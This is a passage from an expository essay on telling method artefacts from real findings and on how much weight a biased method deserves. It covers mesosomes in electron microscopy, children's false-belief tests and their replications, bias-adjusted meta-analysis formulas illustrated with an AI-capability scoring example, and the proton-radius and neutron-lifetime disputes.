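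They proposed that a crack in an unfixed cell usually runs straight across a mesosome, which then looks like the rest of the cell's interior. The mesosome becomes visible only if the crack follows its surface. They thought that fixatives and glycerol both made this more likely. In chilled, unfixed cells, adding glycerol raised the share of views with a mesosome from 6% to 50%.

This was a reasonable objection to Nanninga. But the microscopist adds glycerol too, so it might have created mesosomes, as the fixatives were suspected of doing. Higgins and Daneo-Moore also looked for a similar change in how the cell's outer membrane fractured and did not find one. They acknowledged that they didn't know how glycerol or the fixatives would change the path of the crack.

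They also argued that researchers could change the size of mesosomes by interfering with the cell's production of DNA or protein, which they took as evidence that the structures were real. However, an artefact can also depend on the state of the cell. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) compared *B. subtilis* grown with and without a toxic compound. Mesosome-like structures were common in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the others. The paper accepts that chemical fixatives cause mesosomes, and treats the difference between the two groups as a sign that the compound had damaged the membrane.

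### What frozen slices added

In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) examined unstained slices of several species in glassy ice. They could make out details of about 3 nanometres, and in *Staphylococcus aureus* they saw a membrane 5.5 nanometres thick beneath the cell wall. They concluded that mesosomes are artefacts, which appear in large numbers during fixation with osmium tetroxide.

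These slices answer the objection about cracks. A knife cuts through whatever is in its path, so a mesosome would not have to break along its surface to be visible. The slices also showed the cell's ordinary membranes, so it is unlikely that the microscope missed large bags of folded membrane.

The method had its own faults. Cutting damaged the frozen cells severely, and the researchers had to add glucose to protect them during freezing. But the cutting damage was consistently related to the direction of the knife, so they could recognise it and allow for it. This gave them a better reason to trust the slices than the general claim that freezing is gentler.

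The same slices show why microscopists could not reject everything that was clearer after fixation. The nucleoid, the region that contains a bacterium's DNA, is easy to see in chemically fixed cells. In frozen slices of growing bacteria it was an ill-defined area almost as dense as its surroundings, and it became clearer when the researchers fixed or stained the cells. But genetic experiments had already shown that bacteria have DNA, so the DNA was there even when the nucleoid was hard to see. Nanninga recalls that the nucleoid was also hard to see in his own freeze-fractures, and that this did not mean it was absent.

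If microscopists had assumed that anything visible only after fixation must be an artefact, they would have been right about mesosomes but might have dismissed the nucleoid too. To tell them apart, they needed evidence of how the fixative affected each structure, or evidence of the structure that didn't come from micrographs.

### How a fixative could fold a membrane

Chemical fixation produces mesosomes, but how it does so is less clear. Nanninga cites extensive experiments by Silva and colleagues in 1976 on how mesosome structure varied after fixation. Membrane damage is a plausible cause, since other substances that damage the membrane also make mesosomes more common in prepared cells.

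Studies of other cells suggest how the folding might happen. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) found convoluted membranes after chemical fixation but never after rapid freezing under high pressure. It proposed that fixation dries out the spaces that the membranes enclose without reducing the membranes' area. If a spherical bag loses half its volume and stays spherical, it needs only 63% of its original surface, so more than a third of the membrane is left over and has to fold. Mesosomes may not form in exactly this way, but researchers can test whether treatments that remove more water produce more folding, as the proposal predicts.

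The third premise requires evidence that the suspected step creates the result, but not a complete physical explanation. Comparing fixed and unfixed cells provides that evidence only if the microscopist could have seen the structure in both. Nanninga changed the suspected step and kept the viewing method the same. Dubochet and colleagues then removed the main reason to think that mesosomes were present but invisible in unfixed cells.

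### How microscopists made up their minds

Philosophers and historians disagree about the reasoning that led microscopists to this conclusion. In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to criticise the appeal to robustness, or agreement between techniques. Culp (1994) summarises his case in *Defending Robustness*. For about 15 years, microscopists interpreted pictures from various techniques as evidence for mesosomes, then decided that the same techniques had created them. Rasmussen denied that they had used robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". He thought they had judged experiments by their results, and he compared the episode to the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves.

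Culp replies that Rasmussen's reading of the research was incomplete. *Defending Robustness* argues that the more robust body of data ultimately counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists did use this kind of agreement and were right to.

Slices and fractures of glutaraldehyde-fixed *S. faecalis* cells agreed closely, at 78% and 72%, but both methods used the same fixative and could share its errors, as two harnesses could share a faulty grader. Freeze-fracture without a fixative and frozen-hydrated sectioning both require freezing, but the first cracks the cells and examines a metal copy of the broken surface, while the second cuts them with a knife and views the slices directly. Culp's defence is therefore strongest when it relies on agreement between these two.

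Robert Hudson, whose doubts about combining methods came up earlier, also rejects Culp's account. In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) argues that microscopists used "reliable process reasoning", in which they first looked for reasons to think that a way of preparing cells was reliable, then accepted what it showed. The frozen slices fit this description well, because the researchers could see ordinary membranes in them and recognise the damage from cutting.

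Hudson still has to explain how researchers establish that a process is reliable, which he discusses at the end of his paper. One way is to compare it with other processes, which brings back some of what Culp recommends. Nanninga did this when he learned to interpret freeze-fractures. The technique's inventors had misunderstood how it broke membranes, and Daniel Branton proposed in 1966 that the crack splits a membrane down the middle. To check this, Nanninga fractured fixed cells, thawed them and cut ordinary slices from them. He also made copies of both halves of a broken bacterium. The first time, he had to search huge prints to find the two matching halves.

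Rasmussen's criticism is strongest for the years when most techniques used a fixative and gave the same results. It is weaker for the later evidence, because a researcher could check whether frozen slices showed ordinary membranes without first deciding whether mesosomes existed. Rasmussen later argued that microbiologists' methods were in constant flux, but Hudson reread the same articles and found a consistent method. Nanninga commented that epistemologists "disagree about thinking about science".

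### Asking children about a false belief

The standard test of whether a child understands false beliefs uses a short story. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Children usually begin to answer "the basket" at about four. Most three-year-olds choose the box, where the marble really is.

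The simplest explanation is that three-year-olds do not yet understand that someone can believe something false. Another possibility is that they understand this but find the rest of the test too hard, because they also have to follow the story, understand the question and resist the temptation to point to the marble.

*Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes a more specific version of the second explanation. The child's mind produces two possible beliefs for Sally, one true and one false, and by default selects the one that matches what the child knows. The child needs enough self-control to override this default, so a three-year-old could represent Sally's false belief correctly and still give the wrong answer.

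If this is right, the wrong answers are partly an artefact of the question. Psychologists who hold this view argue for tests that use little or no language and do not ask the child for an answer.

### Measuring where infants look

Onishi and Baillargeon published the best-known test of this kind in 2005. Infants aged 15 months watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes while she could not see it. When she had missed the move, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy than if she reached into the empty one. The puppet shows about gravity used the same method, which psychologists call "violation of expectation". Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the infants had expected the woman to act on her false belief.

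Other researchers used anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks before someone acts. In a 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, two-year-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief would be expected to search. Others tested whether toddlers took an adult's mistake into account when helping. *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews two decades of research on how infants make sense of other people's actions, including work on false beliefs.

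These methods are closer to spontaneous behaviour than an interview is, and they avoid most of the demands of language. But a look is harder to interpret than an answer. A child who says "the basket" has told the psychologist which place they chose, whereas the psychologist has to infer why an infant looked several seconds longer at one scene than at another. The infant may have learned that people search where they last saw something, without understanding that people have beliefs. Or the infant may have expected the woman to make a mistake because she didn't know about the move, which is simpler than attributing a particular false belief to her.

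### Failed replications

By 2018 several groups had failed to reproduce these results, both in anticipatory-looking tests with toddlers and older children and in some tests using other methods. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) revisited the influential claim that both 25-month-olds and adults take another person's false belief into account in their anticipatory looking.

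Some attempts failed with adults too. Adults understand false beliefs, so if where they look doesn't reveal this, the test can miss an ability that is there. A toddler's failure is therefore weaker evidence that the toddler lacks the ability, but it is also harder to claim that where people look directly shows what they understand.

Chance may explain some of the difference between early and later results. Suppose toddlers' looks differ between two conditions by a fifth of a standard deviation. A study with 20 toddlers in each condition will find a significant difference in the right direction only about 9% of the time. To be significant, the estimate must be at least 0.62 standard deviations, about three times the true value. If journals mostly publish significant results, the effect will look large and reliable until someone repeats the study. A study with 260 toddlers per condition would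 detect the same difference about 63% of the time.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2 is a collaboration between many laboratories that tests how robust these measures are. Its researchers included Ágnes Melinda Kovács, who had co-written one of the earlier studies that supported early understanding. The researchers wrote much of the paper before collecting the main data and left blanks for the results, which made it harder to change the hypothesis to suit the findings.

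The researchers began with the distinction between knowledge and ignorance, which is simpler than the one between true and false beliefs. The films showed one animated character chasing another, which ended up in one of two places. The chaser either knew which one or did not. The researchers recorded where viewers looked before the chaser acted. Viewers who kept track of what the chaser knew should have looked to the correct place more often when the chaser knew where the other character was.

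*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that 703 adults clearly distinguished between knowledge and ignorance. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, though the researchers called the toddler results "less conclusive" than those for adults.

The adults' success shows that the films and measurements could detect the distinction in at least one group that could make it. Toddlers in the pilot studies had also looked ahead to where a character's goal would take it, so they could follow a simple chase and anticipate the next step. These checks make it less likely that the toddlers failed only because the procedure did not work. But the main films may still have been harder for toddlers to follow than the pilot films, or the toddlers may have made the distinction too weakly for the study to detect.

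### Replies from defenders of early understanding

ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs, but this gives defenders of anticipatory looking only a weak reply. A child who can work out that someone holds a false belief should normally be able to tell whether that person knows where something is. The toddlers' failure on this simpler distinction therefore counts against the claim that anticipatory looking reveals an understanding of false beliefs.

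A better reply is that the study measured only anticipatory looking, in which the child has to predict what the person will do and look to the right place in time. Onishi and Baillargeon used violation of expectation, which may be easier because the child only has to react after the person has acted. A null result for anticipatory looking therefore does not directly contradict theirs.

Defenders can also cite evidence from tests that do not depend on how long infants look or where they look next. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers took intentions into account when judging someone whose false belief about a toy's location prevented a good outcome. They did so well before the age at which children connect beliefs to social behaviour in spoken tests. Toddlers may pay more attention to others' beliefs when judging whether someone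 is helpful than when watching a neutral chase.

This variety of methods is a good reason not to dismiss early understanding. But several small studies with different methods can all be wrong if researchers mainly publish positive results. Each method also needs to work when an independent laboratory repeats it.

The replies also weaken the case for treating looking as the purer measure. If toddlers succeed only with certain films, timings or social situations, looking tests also place demands on them. A psychologist who uses those demands to explain away a failed replication can no longer assume that only spoken questions interfere with a child's performance.

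### What would show that the question is to blame

Reproducibility doesn't establish whether the results are artefacts in either case. Mesosomes were illusory, yet they appeared reliably in laboratories around the world (Allchin, 2022, *The Very Reproducible (But Illusory) Mesosome*). The well-established finding that children start to pass spoken tests at about four could likewise be a stable effect of the question. But results from looking tests that other laboratories cannot reliably reproduce are a poor basis for calling the spoken results an artefact.

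The larger difference between the cases is in the evidence about the rival method. Microscopists could add a fixative to cells from the same culture, change nothing else and see mesosomes appear. When a psychologist compares where 15-month-olds look with what three-year-olds answer, the age, the story, the response and the scoring all differ, and any of them could explain the gap between the two results.

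A closer equivalent would be to give three-year-olds the same story and spoken question but change one demand at a time. For example, Anne could take the marble away instead of putting it in the box, so the child would not be tempted to point to the box. If many more children then said "the basket", this would be evidence that the temptation had hidden something they understood. This is the same kind of test as restoring a model's discarded reasoning and seeing whether its score rises.

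The psychologist would then have to check that the new version had not made the right answer too easy. With the marble gone, the basket is the only hiding place left in the story, and a child might name it for that reason alone. In a control story, Sally could watch Anne take the marble away. Children who understand the question should then no longer expect Sally to look in the basket. If children still answered "the basket", their success in the first story would not show that they had understood her false belief.

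## How much weight a less faithful method deserves

Testers who accept the first three premises still need the fourth, that a flawed method's results add no information about the question. Few flawed methods are that uninformative. If researchers can estimate how large a method's errors usually are, they can calculate how much weight it deserves.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its customers' tasks a model can solve. Method A, the closest method, runs the model inside the company's product, and staff check each result by hand. This is slow, so they try only 40 tasks. The model solves 24, or 60%, with a standard error of about 8 points. Method B is an automated test of 620 similar tasks, on which the model scores 45% with a standard error of 2 points. The staff believe A has no bias. They think B is typically off by about 10 points, because its software differs from the product's,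 but they don't know in which direction.

### The best weight

Let *a* be A's standard error and *b* be B's. Nobody knows B's bias, so treat it as a random quantity with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *t*. If *w* is the weight on B, the combined estimate is (1 − *w*)A + *w*B. As long as the errors are independent, its variance is:

(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²(*b*² + *t*²)

This is smallest when (1 − *w*)*a*² equals *w*(*b*² + *t*²), which gives:

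*w* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*² + *t*²)

The standard error of the combined estimate is then *a*√(1 − *w*).

In the example, B's weight is 64/(64 + 4 + 100), or 0.38. The combined estimate is 54.3% with a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with 60% and 8 points if the staff drop B. To get the same standard error from method A alone, they would have to check about 25 more tasks by hand.

Running B on more tasks would hardly help, since its weight would rise only to 0.39 even with no random error. Running A on more tasks would make a large difference. With about 600, *a* would fall to 2 points and B's weight to less than 0.04, so the staff could drop B and lose almost nothing.

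The answer depends heavily on *t*:

| Typical bias of B (*t*) | Weight on B | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.94 | 45.9% | 1.9 |
| 5 points | 0.69 | 49.7% | 4.5 |
| 10 points | 0.38 | 54.3% | 6.3 |
| 20 points | 0.14 | 57.9% | 7.4 |
| 40 points | 0.04 | 59.4% | 7.8 |

If the staff assume that B has no bias, B gets nearly all the weight because it is so precise. As *t* grows, B's weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches A's 60%. Discarding B is therefore the limiting case, in which its bias could be any size.

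Even if the staff don't know *t*, a rough guess is often good enough. Suppose B's typical bias is 10 points. If the staff assume it is zero, they will report a standard error of 1.9 points when their typical error is actually 9.6, which is worse than the 8 they would get from A alone. If they guess 5, their typical error is about 7.4 points, which is better than using A alone. In this example, any guess above 4, however high, beats discarding B.

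### Other kinds of bias

Method A may be biased too, and doubts about the closest method are a reason to rely more on the other. The staff who check A's results might be too generous, for example, or the 40 tasks might be unusual. If A's bias has a standard deviation of 6 points and is unrelated to B's, *a*² in the formula becomes 64 + 36, B's weight rises to 0.49, and the estimate falls to 52.6%.

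A bias that both methods share is harder to deal with, because combining the scores does not remove it. If the company drew both sets of tasks from its easiest customers, both scores will be too high by a similar amount. B's weight stays at 0.38, but a shared bias of typically 6 points raises the standard error of the combined estimate from 6.3 to 8.7 points.

A less faithful method can deserve more weight when researchers know the direction of its bias. Suppose B's software sometimes loses the model's work but never helps it, so B's score can only be too low. If the possible errors follow the lower half of the earlier bell curve, they average about 8 points with a standard deviation of about 6. The staff can add 8 points to B's score, making it 53%, and use 6 for *t*. B's weight then rises to 0.62, the estimate rises to 55.7%, and the standard error falls to 5.0.

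A method that can only underestimate the true rate also gives a lower bound on it. Here the bound adds little, because A's result already makes a true rate below 45% unlikely. But if B had given 70%, the staff could be fairly confident that the true rate was at least 67%, regardless of A's result. This is why the highest valid score matters so much in estimates of maximum capability.

The formula also assumes that B's bias is unrelated to the true value, so that B gives higher scores to better systems. If a fault in B's grader made every model score about 45%, B's result would contain no information and deserve no weight, even if its error for this model were only 15 points. The staff can check for this by running B on a much weaker model and a much stronger one. If both score about 45%, the fourth premise is true for B.

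### Where an estimate of the bias can come from

The best way to estimate *t* is usually from earlier systems that researchers have tested both ways. Suppose the company has tested other models under A and B, and the gaps between the two scores have a standard deviation of 13 points. Their variance is 169, of which random error accounts for *a*² + *b*², or 68. That leaves 101, so *t* is about 10. If the average gap isn't zero, the company can subtract it from B's score as a correction.

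Researchers often have too few systems to do this. With only five earlier models, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the gaps would run from about 8 points to 37. Across that range, *t* rises from 0 to more than 36, and B's weight falls from 0.94 to 0.05. The new model may also differ from the old ones in a way that affects B.

Researchers in medicine can use much larger collections of results. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* describes a study of 228 meta-analyses, each of which statistically combines the results of several studies. Trials with problems in randomisation or blinding exaggerated treatment effects by roughly 10% on average. Because this average covers many kinds of treatment, it is only a starting point for judging a particular trial.

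The disagreement between A and B is a poor basis for setting *t*. A gap of 15 points is a single observation, and using it this way assumes that B caused the gap. A small gap wouldn't show that *t* is small either, because a biased method can agree with a noisy one by chance.

When the estimate of *t* is largely a guess, researchers should check whether their decision depends on it. Suppose the company will use the model if it can solve at least half of the tasks. The combined estimate reaches 50% once *t* is above 5.3 points, so the staff only need to decide whether B is typically out by more than about 5 points.

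*A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* applies a similar idea to medical treatments. For each estimate, it calculates how much bias it would take to change the recommended treatment. If the company trusted B completely, the estimate would be 45.9%, and correcting for a downward bias of only 4.4 points in B would be enough to raise it to half.

Researchers can also use a range instead of a single value. *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty* (Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues, 2022) expresses ignorance about biases as bounds on probabilities. In a simple version of this, the company could say that *t* lies between 5 and 20 points and report that the best estimate is between 49.7% and 57.9%.

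### Rules that researchers already use

The usual starting point for combining results is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, or 1/SE². *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains that these weights minimise the uncertainty of the combined estimate. Using them on the assumption that every study estimates the same quantity is called a fixed-effect meta-analysis. For A and B, it gives the same answer as setting *t* to zero.

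Physicists often check this assumption with the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge. They take each result's distance from the weighted average, divide it by the result's standard error, square it, and add up the squares to get χ². For *n* results, the ratio is:

√(χ²/(*n* − 1))

If the stated errors are right, the ratio should be close to 1. If it is larger, they multiply the average's uncertainty by it. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles measurements of subatomic particles, calls its version a scale factor. In the group's neutron listing, Navas and colleagues (2025) average eight measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The χ² is 23.3, which gives a scale factor of √(23.3/7), or 1.8, so the group nearly doubles the uncertainty.

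This correction assumes that every experimenter has underestimated their errors by the same factor. It widens the uncertainty but does not move the average, so a precise and badly biased result keeps its large weight. It is also unreliable when there are few results. If two laboratories have both understated their errors by half, the ratio will still be below 1 about 38% of the time, and the uncertainty will not be widened.

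Medical researchers more often use a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the studies estimate different but related quantities. Each study's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of those quantities. This gives smaller studies relatively more weight (Cochrane training presentation, 2022), because adding the same τ² to every variance makes the variances more alike.

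For A and B, a standard way of estimating τ² is to subtract 68 from the squared gap of 225 and halve the result, giving 78.5. The table compares the rules:

| Rule | Weight on B | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only A | 0 | 60% | 8.0 |
| Allow for a bias of 10 points in B | 0.38 | 54.3% | 6.3 |
| Random effects | 0.63 | 50.5% | 7.2 |
| Fixed effect | 0.94 | 45.9% | 1.9 |
| Fixed effect with the Birge ratio | 0.94 | 45.9% | 3.5 |

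The random-effects rule gives B more weight than A because it can't account for the staff's belief that B is the flawed method. It treats the gap between them as variation around a common average, and that average may not be what the company wants to know. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* similarly distinguishes variation among studies, which random effects can handle, from systematic bias, which is harder to handle.

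Two methods also provide almost no information about τ. If their results differ by 15 points, a 95% interval for τ runs from zero to more than 300 points, on a scale that only goes up to 100. A third method would narrow the interval, but it would still be very wide.

Explicit bias adjustment comes closest to the formula for A and B. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) re-examined eight studies of a treatment in antenatal care, only one of which was a randomised trial. They used expert opinion to describe the likely size and uncertainty of each study's biases, considering both how rigorous the study was and how relevant it was to UK patients. Researchers using this approach subtract the expected bias from each result and add the uncertainty about the bias to the result's variance.

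The flawed studies still contributed to the combined estimate after the adjustment. The adjustment moved the estimate about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance, which made the interval about 1.7 times as wide.

The result can only be as good as the experts' opinions. A mistaken opinion about one study may not matter much when there are eight, but it can decide the answer when there are only two or three methods. Experts who already know the results may also find large biases in those they dislike.

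Some researchers use a simpler scheme that sets the weights by type of study. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one by Spiegelhalter and Best, which gives randomised trials a quality weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. In their model, a weight of 0.2 means the variance of the study's own bias is four times that of the bias common to all the studies. But the scheme gives a careful registry study the same weight as a careless one.

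Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, strongly discouraged scales that reduce a study's quality to a single score in a 2017 edition of its handbook. In its current standards, Cochrane describes it as "highly desirable" for reviewers to take the risk of bias into account when they combine studies, for example by analysing high-risk and low-risk studies separately or by restricting the analysis to low-risk studies.

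Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages reviewers who leave studies at high risk of bias out of an analysis to repeat it with those studies included, to show whether the conclusion changes. Restricting the analysis therefore doesn't mean discarding the excluded results. Cochrane's reviewers also judge each study by its methods, such as how it assigned patients to treatments, so a study doesn't become high-risk merely because its result is unusual.

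The advice depends on enough good studies remaining. If there are 20 and reviewers remove 12, they can still check whether the other eight agree. With two methods, removing one leaves a single result and nothing to compare it with. A "high risk" label also doesn't give the size or direction of the bias, so it can't be used to set a value for *t*.

### The radius of the proton

A Task Group of CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, publishes recommended values of physical constants. It finds the set of values that best fits all the measurements at once, in a calculation it calls an adjustment. In 2010 it had to decide how to treat a new measurement of the proton's charge radius that disagreed with the others.

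Physicists had measured the proton's radius mainly by firing electrons at protons and observing how the electrons scattered, or by measuring the light frequencies at which hydrogen atoms change energy. The proton's size slightly shifts these frequencies because the electron spends a little of its time inside the proton. The new experiment replaced hydrogen's electron with a muon, a similar particle about 207 times as heavy. A muon orbits much closer to the proton, which makes the shift far larger and the measurement more precise.

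Muonic hydrogen gave a proton radius of 0.8417 ± 0.0007 femtometres (fm, millionths of a billionth of a metre). The Task Group's other data gave 0.8775 ± 0.0051 fm, a gap of about seven times its standard error. *Deuteron charge radius and Rydberg constant from spectroscopy data in atomic deuterium* (2016) reports that measurements of ordinary hydrogen by themselves gave 0.8764 ± 0.0089 fm, four standard errors from the muonic value, so the scattering data alone did not cause the gap.

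The 2010 edition of *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) describes trial adjustments that included the muonic radius. In these, theoretical predictions for hydrogen and deuterium no longer generally agreed with the measured frequencies. The Task Group left the muonic value out because it made the data less consistent and because of its effect on the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of hydrogen's energy levels. The group recommended a proton radius of 0.8775 fm.

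Caution was reasonable in 2010 because the muonic result came from a single experiment of a new kind, while many measurements by two different methods supported the older value. But inconsistency doesn't show which side is wrong. The trial adjustments would have looked the same if the muonic value was right and the ordinary hydrogen data had hidden errors.

The stated uncertainty is harder to defend. By recommending ±0.0051 fm, the Task Group in effect gave the muonic result no weight, even though it had found no specific fault in it. The established rules would have given very different answers:

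| Treatment of the two values | Radius in fm |
|---|---|
| Leave out the muonic value | 0.8775 ± 0.0051 |
| Random effects | 0.859 ± 0.018 |
| Fixed effect with the Birge ratio | 0.842 ± 0.005 |

The random-effects estimate would probably have been the fairest summary in 2010, because nobody knew which side was wrong and its interval covers both values. The formula that allows for bias in only one method helps only if researchers assign the possible bias to the right method, and it would have done badly here. If the Task Group had suspected only the muonic value and set *t* to 0.035 fm, the result would have been 0.877 ± 0.005 fm, almost the same as leaving that value out.

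Excluding the muonic result was less reasonable in 2014. By then, the muonic hydrogen team had measured a second transition and published a consistent, more precise value of 0.8409 fm. The same team had done both experiments, so a shared error was still possible. The Task Group still left it out while the disagreement was unexplained, and recommended 0.8751 ± 0.0061 fm.

In its 2018 adjustment, the Task Group included muonic hydrogen and recommended a proton radius of 0.8414 ± 0.0019 fm. New measurements of ordinary hydrogen had contributed to this change. In 2017, a group in Garching obtained about 0.834 ± 0.010 fm, close to the muonic value, although a group in Paris obtained 0.877 ± 0.013 fm a year later. The conflict had given physicists a reason to repeat measurements that had seemed settled. The Task Group had also helped by publishing its trial adjustments, so anyone could see how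 including the muonic result would have changed the recommended value.

For 2022, the Task Group excluded a different set of results, the radii from electron scattering. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) gives three reasons. Physicists disagree about how to analyse the data, and different analyses can give significantly different radii. The two most recent data sets for the proton conflict under some analyses of the earlier one. The uncertainties in the scattering radii are also well over ten times as large as those from the muonic measurements.

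These are better reasons than inconsistency alone, because they identify a problem in how researchers obtain the excluded values. The exclusion also has little effect, since a result with ten times the standard error would get only about 1% of the weight even if it had no bias. In 2010, by contrast, the excluded result was the most precise, and a fixed-effect average would have given it 98% of the weight.

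### The lifetime of the neutron

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus lasts nearly 15 minutes on average before it decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. In a bottle experiment, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after different times. In a beam experiment, they count the neutrons in a beam and the particles that appear when some of them decay.

Beam and bottle measurements of the neutron's lifetime have disagreed for years. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the most precise averages as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds for beams and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds for magnetic bottles, a gap of about five standard errors. In September 2025, representatives of all the neutron-lifetime experiments then operating met and discussed how to resolve it.

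The Particle Data Group used to average beam and bottle results together. Its 2017 listing gave a neutron lifetime of 880.2 ± 1.0 seconds, with a scale factor of 1.9 (Patrignani et al., 2017). One beam experiment (Yue et al., 2013) contributed 11.2 of the total χ² of 18.2. By the 2020 edition, the group was averaging only bottle experiments (Zyla et al., 2020).

According to the Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE* listing, the current average neutron lifetime is 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, from eight bottle experiments, and including the beam result would give 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds and raise the scale factor from 1.8 to 2.2. The 878.6 figure also appeared in 2025, before the group replaced one bottle result with a newer one, so it may be slightly out of date.

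The listing gives no reason for leaving out the beam result and only refers readers to a published discussion of the disagreement. Precision can't be the whole reason, because the listing describes the beam result's error as comparable with the others'. Disagreement with the average can't be the whole reason either, because the group kept a bottle experiment by Serebrov and colleagues that contributed 11.0 of the χ² of 23.3 in the 2025 listing, almost as much as the beam result had contributed in 2017.

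A better reason came from theory. Physicists can predict the neutron's lifetime from *g*A, a quantity they measure in separate experiments on neutron decay. The predicted lifetime is proportional to 1/(1 + 3*g*A²). Measurements of *g*A before 2002 averaged 1.2637, while later ones, which needed smaller corrections, averaged 1.2755. This change shortens the predicted lifetime by about 14 seconds. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) explains that the newer values of *g*A give a lifetime that agrees well with the bottle measurements.

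This evidence was useful because it didn't depend on either set of lifetime measurements. However, the prediction depends on discarding the older measurements of *g*A, so physicists still have to choose between conflicting measurements, this time of *g*A. The older experiments needed larger corrections, which is a good reason to prefer the newer ones but doesn't prove that they are right.

Bottle experiments can be biased too, because they give too short a lifetime if neutrons escape or the walls absorb them, and physicists have to correct for these losses. One early bottle result of 887.6 seconds agreed with the beam results until a reanalysis of the losses reduced it to 882.5 seconds. Yue and colleagues improved the measurement that caused most of the uncertainty in an earlier beam result, and their new value was 1.4 seconds further from the bottle results than the earlier one.

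The two methods might also have measured different things. In 2018, Fornal and Grinstein proposed that about 1% of neutrons decay into unknown "dark" particles without producing a proton. A bottle experiment would count these neutrons as gone, while a beam experiment that counts protons would miss their decays. If the true lifetime were 878.4 seconds, the beam experiment would give 878.4/0.99, or about 887 seconds, very close to the measured value.

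If Fornal and Grinstein were right, averaging the two results would make no sense, and the difference would be an important discovery. But the theoretical prediction covers only ordinary decays, the kind a beam experiment detects, and with the newer values of *g*A it matches the bottle results. That rules out a 1% share of dark decays, though smaller shares remain possible.

Given what physicists knew by 2020, leaving the beam result out of the average was reasonable, but the group should have stated its reasons. Leaving it out makes little difference to the average. If the bottle average has an uncertainty of 0.4 seconds and the beam result about 2.2, the beam result would get only 3% of the weight even with no allowance for bias. The exclusion has more effect on the stated uncertainty, and a reader who sees only the average would not learn that two kinds of experiment disagree. The group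 mostly avoids this problem by printing the beam result and the alternative average in the same listing.

Later evidence has mostly supported the bottle measurements. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) reports that a group at the Japanese accelerator centre J-PARC released a new beam result of 877.2 seconds at the end of 2024, with a statistical error of 1.7 seconds and a systematic error of about 4. The J-PARC experiment counts electrons instead of protons. Its result is a little over two standard errors below the older beam results, which suggests that the fault may lie in counting protons rather than in using a beam.

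Astronomers can also estimate the neutron's lifetime from the amount of helium formed just after the Big Bang, because neutrons that had not decayed within a few minutes mostly ended up in helium. In September 2026, *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) used measurements from the Large Binocular Telescope to infer a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds. This agrees with the bottle results and is 2.4 standard errors below the result from beam experiments that count protons. The estimate assumes the standard account of how the first nuclei formed, and its uncertainty is more than ten times that of the bottle average. It also came after the January 15, 2026 cut-off for the current edition of the Particle Data Group's review (Takahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Tables*).

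Nobody has yet found the cause of the disagreement. If a beam experiment fails to count some of its protons, neutrons will seem to decay more slowly than they do. *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025) examines hydrogen gas in the apparatus as part of a search for effects that would make the measured lifetime too long. Other physicists plan to send pulses of neutrons through superfluid helium, a new method whose errors should differ from those of the existing experiments.
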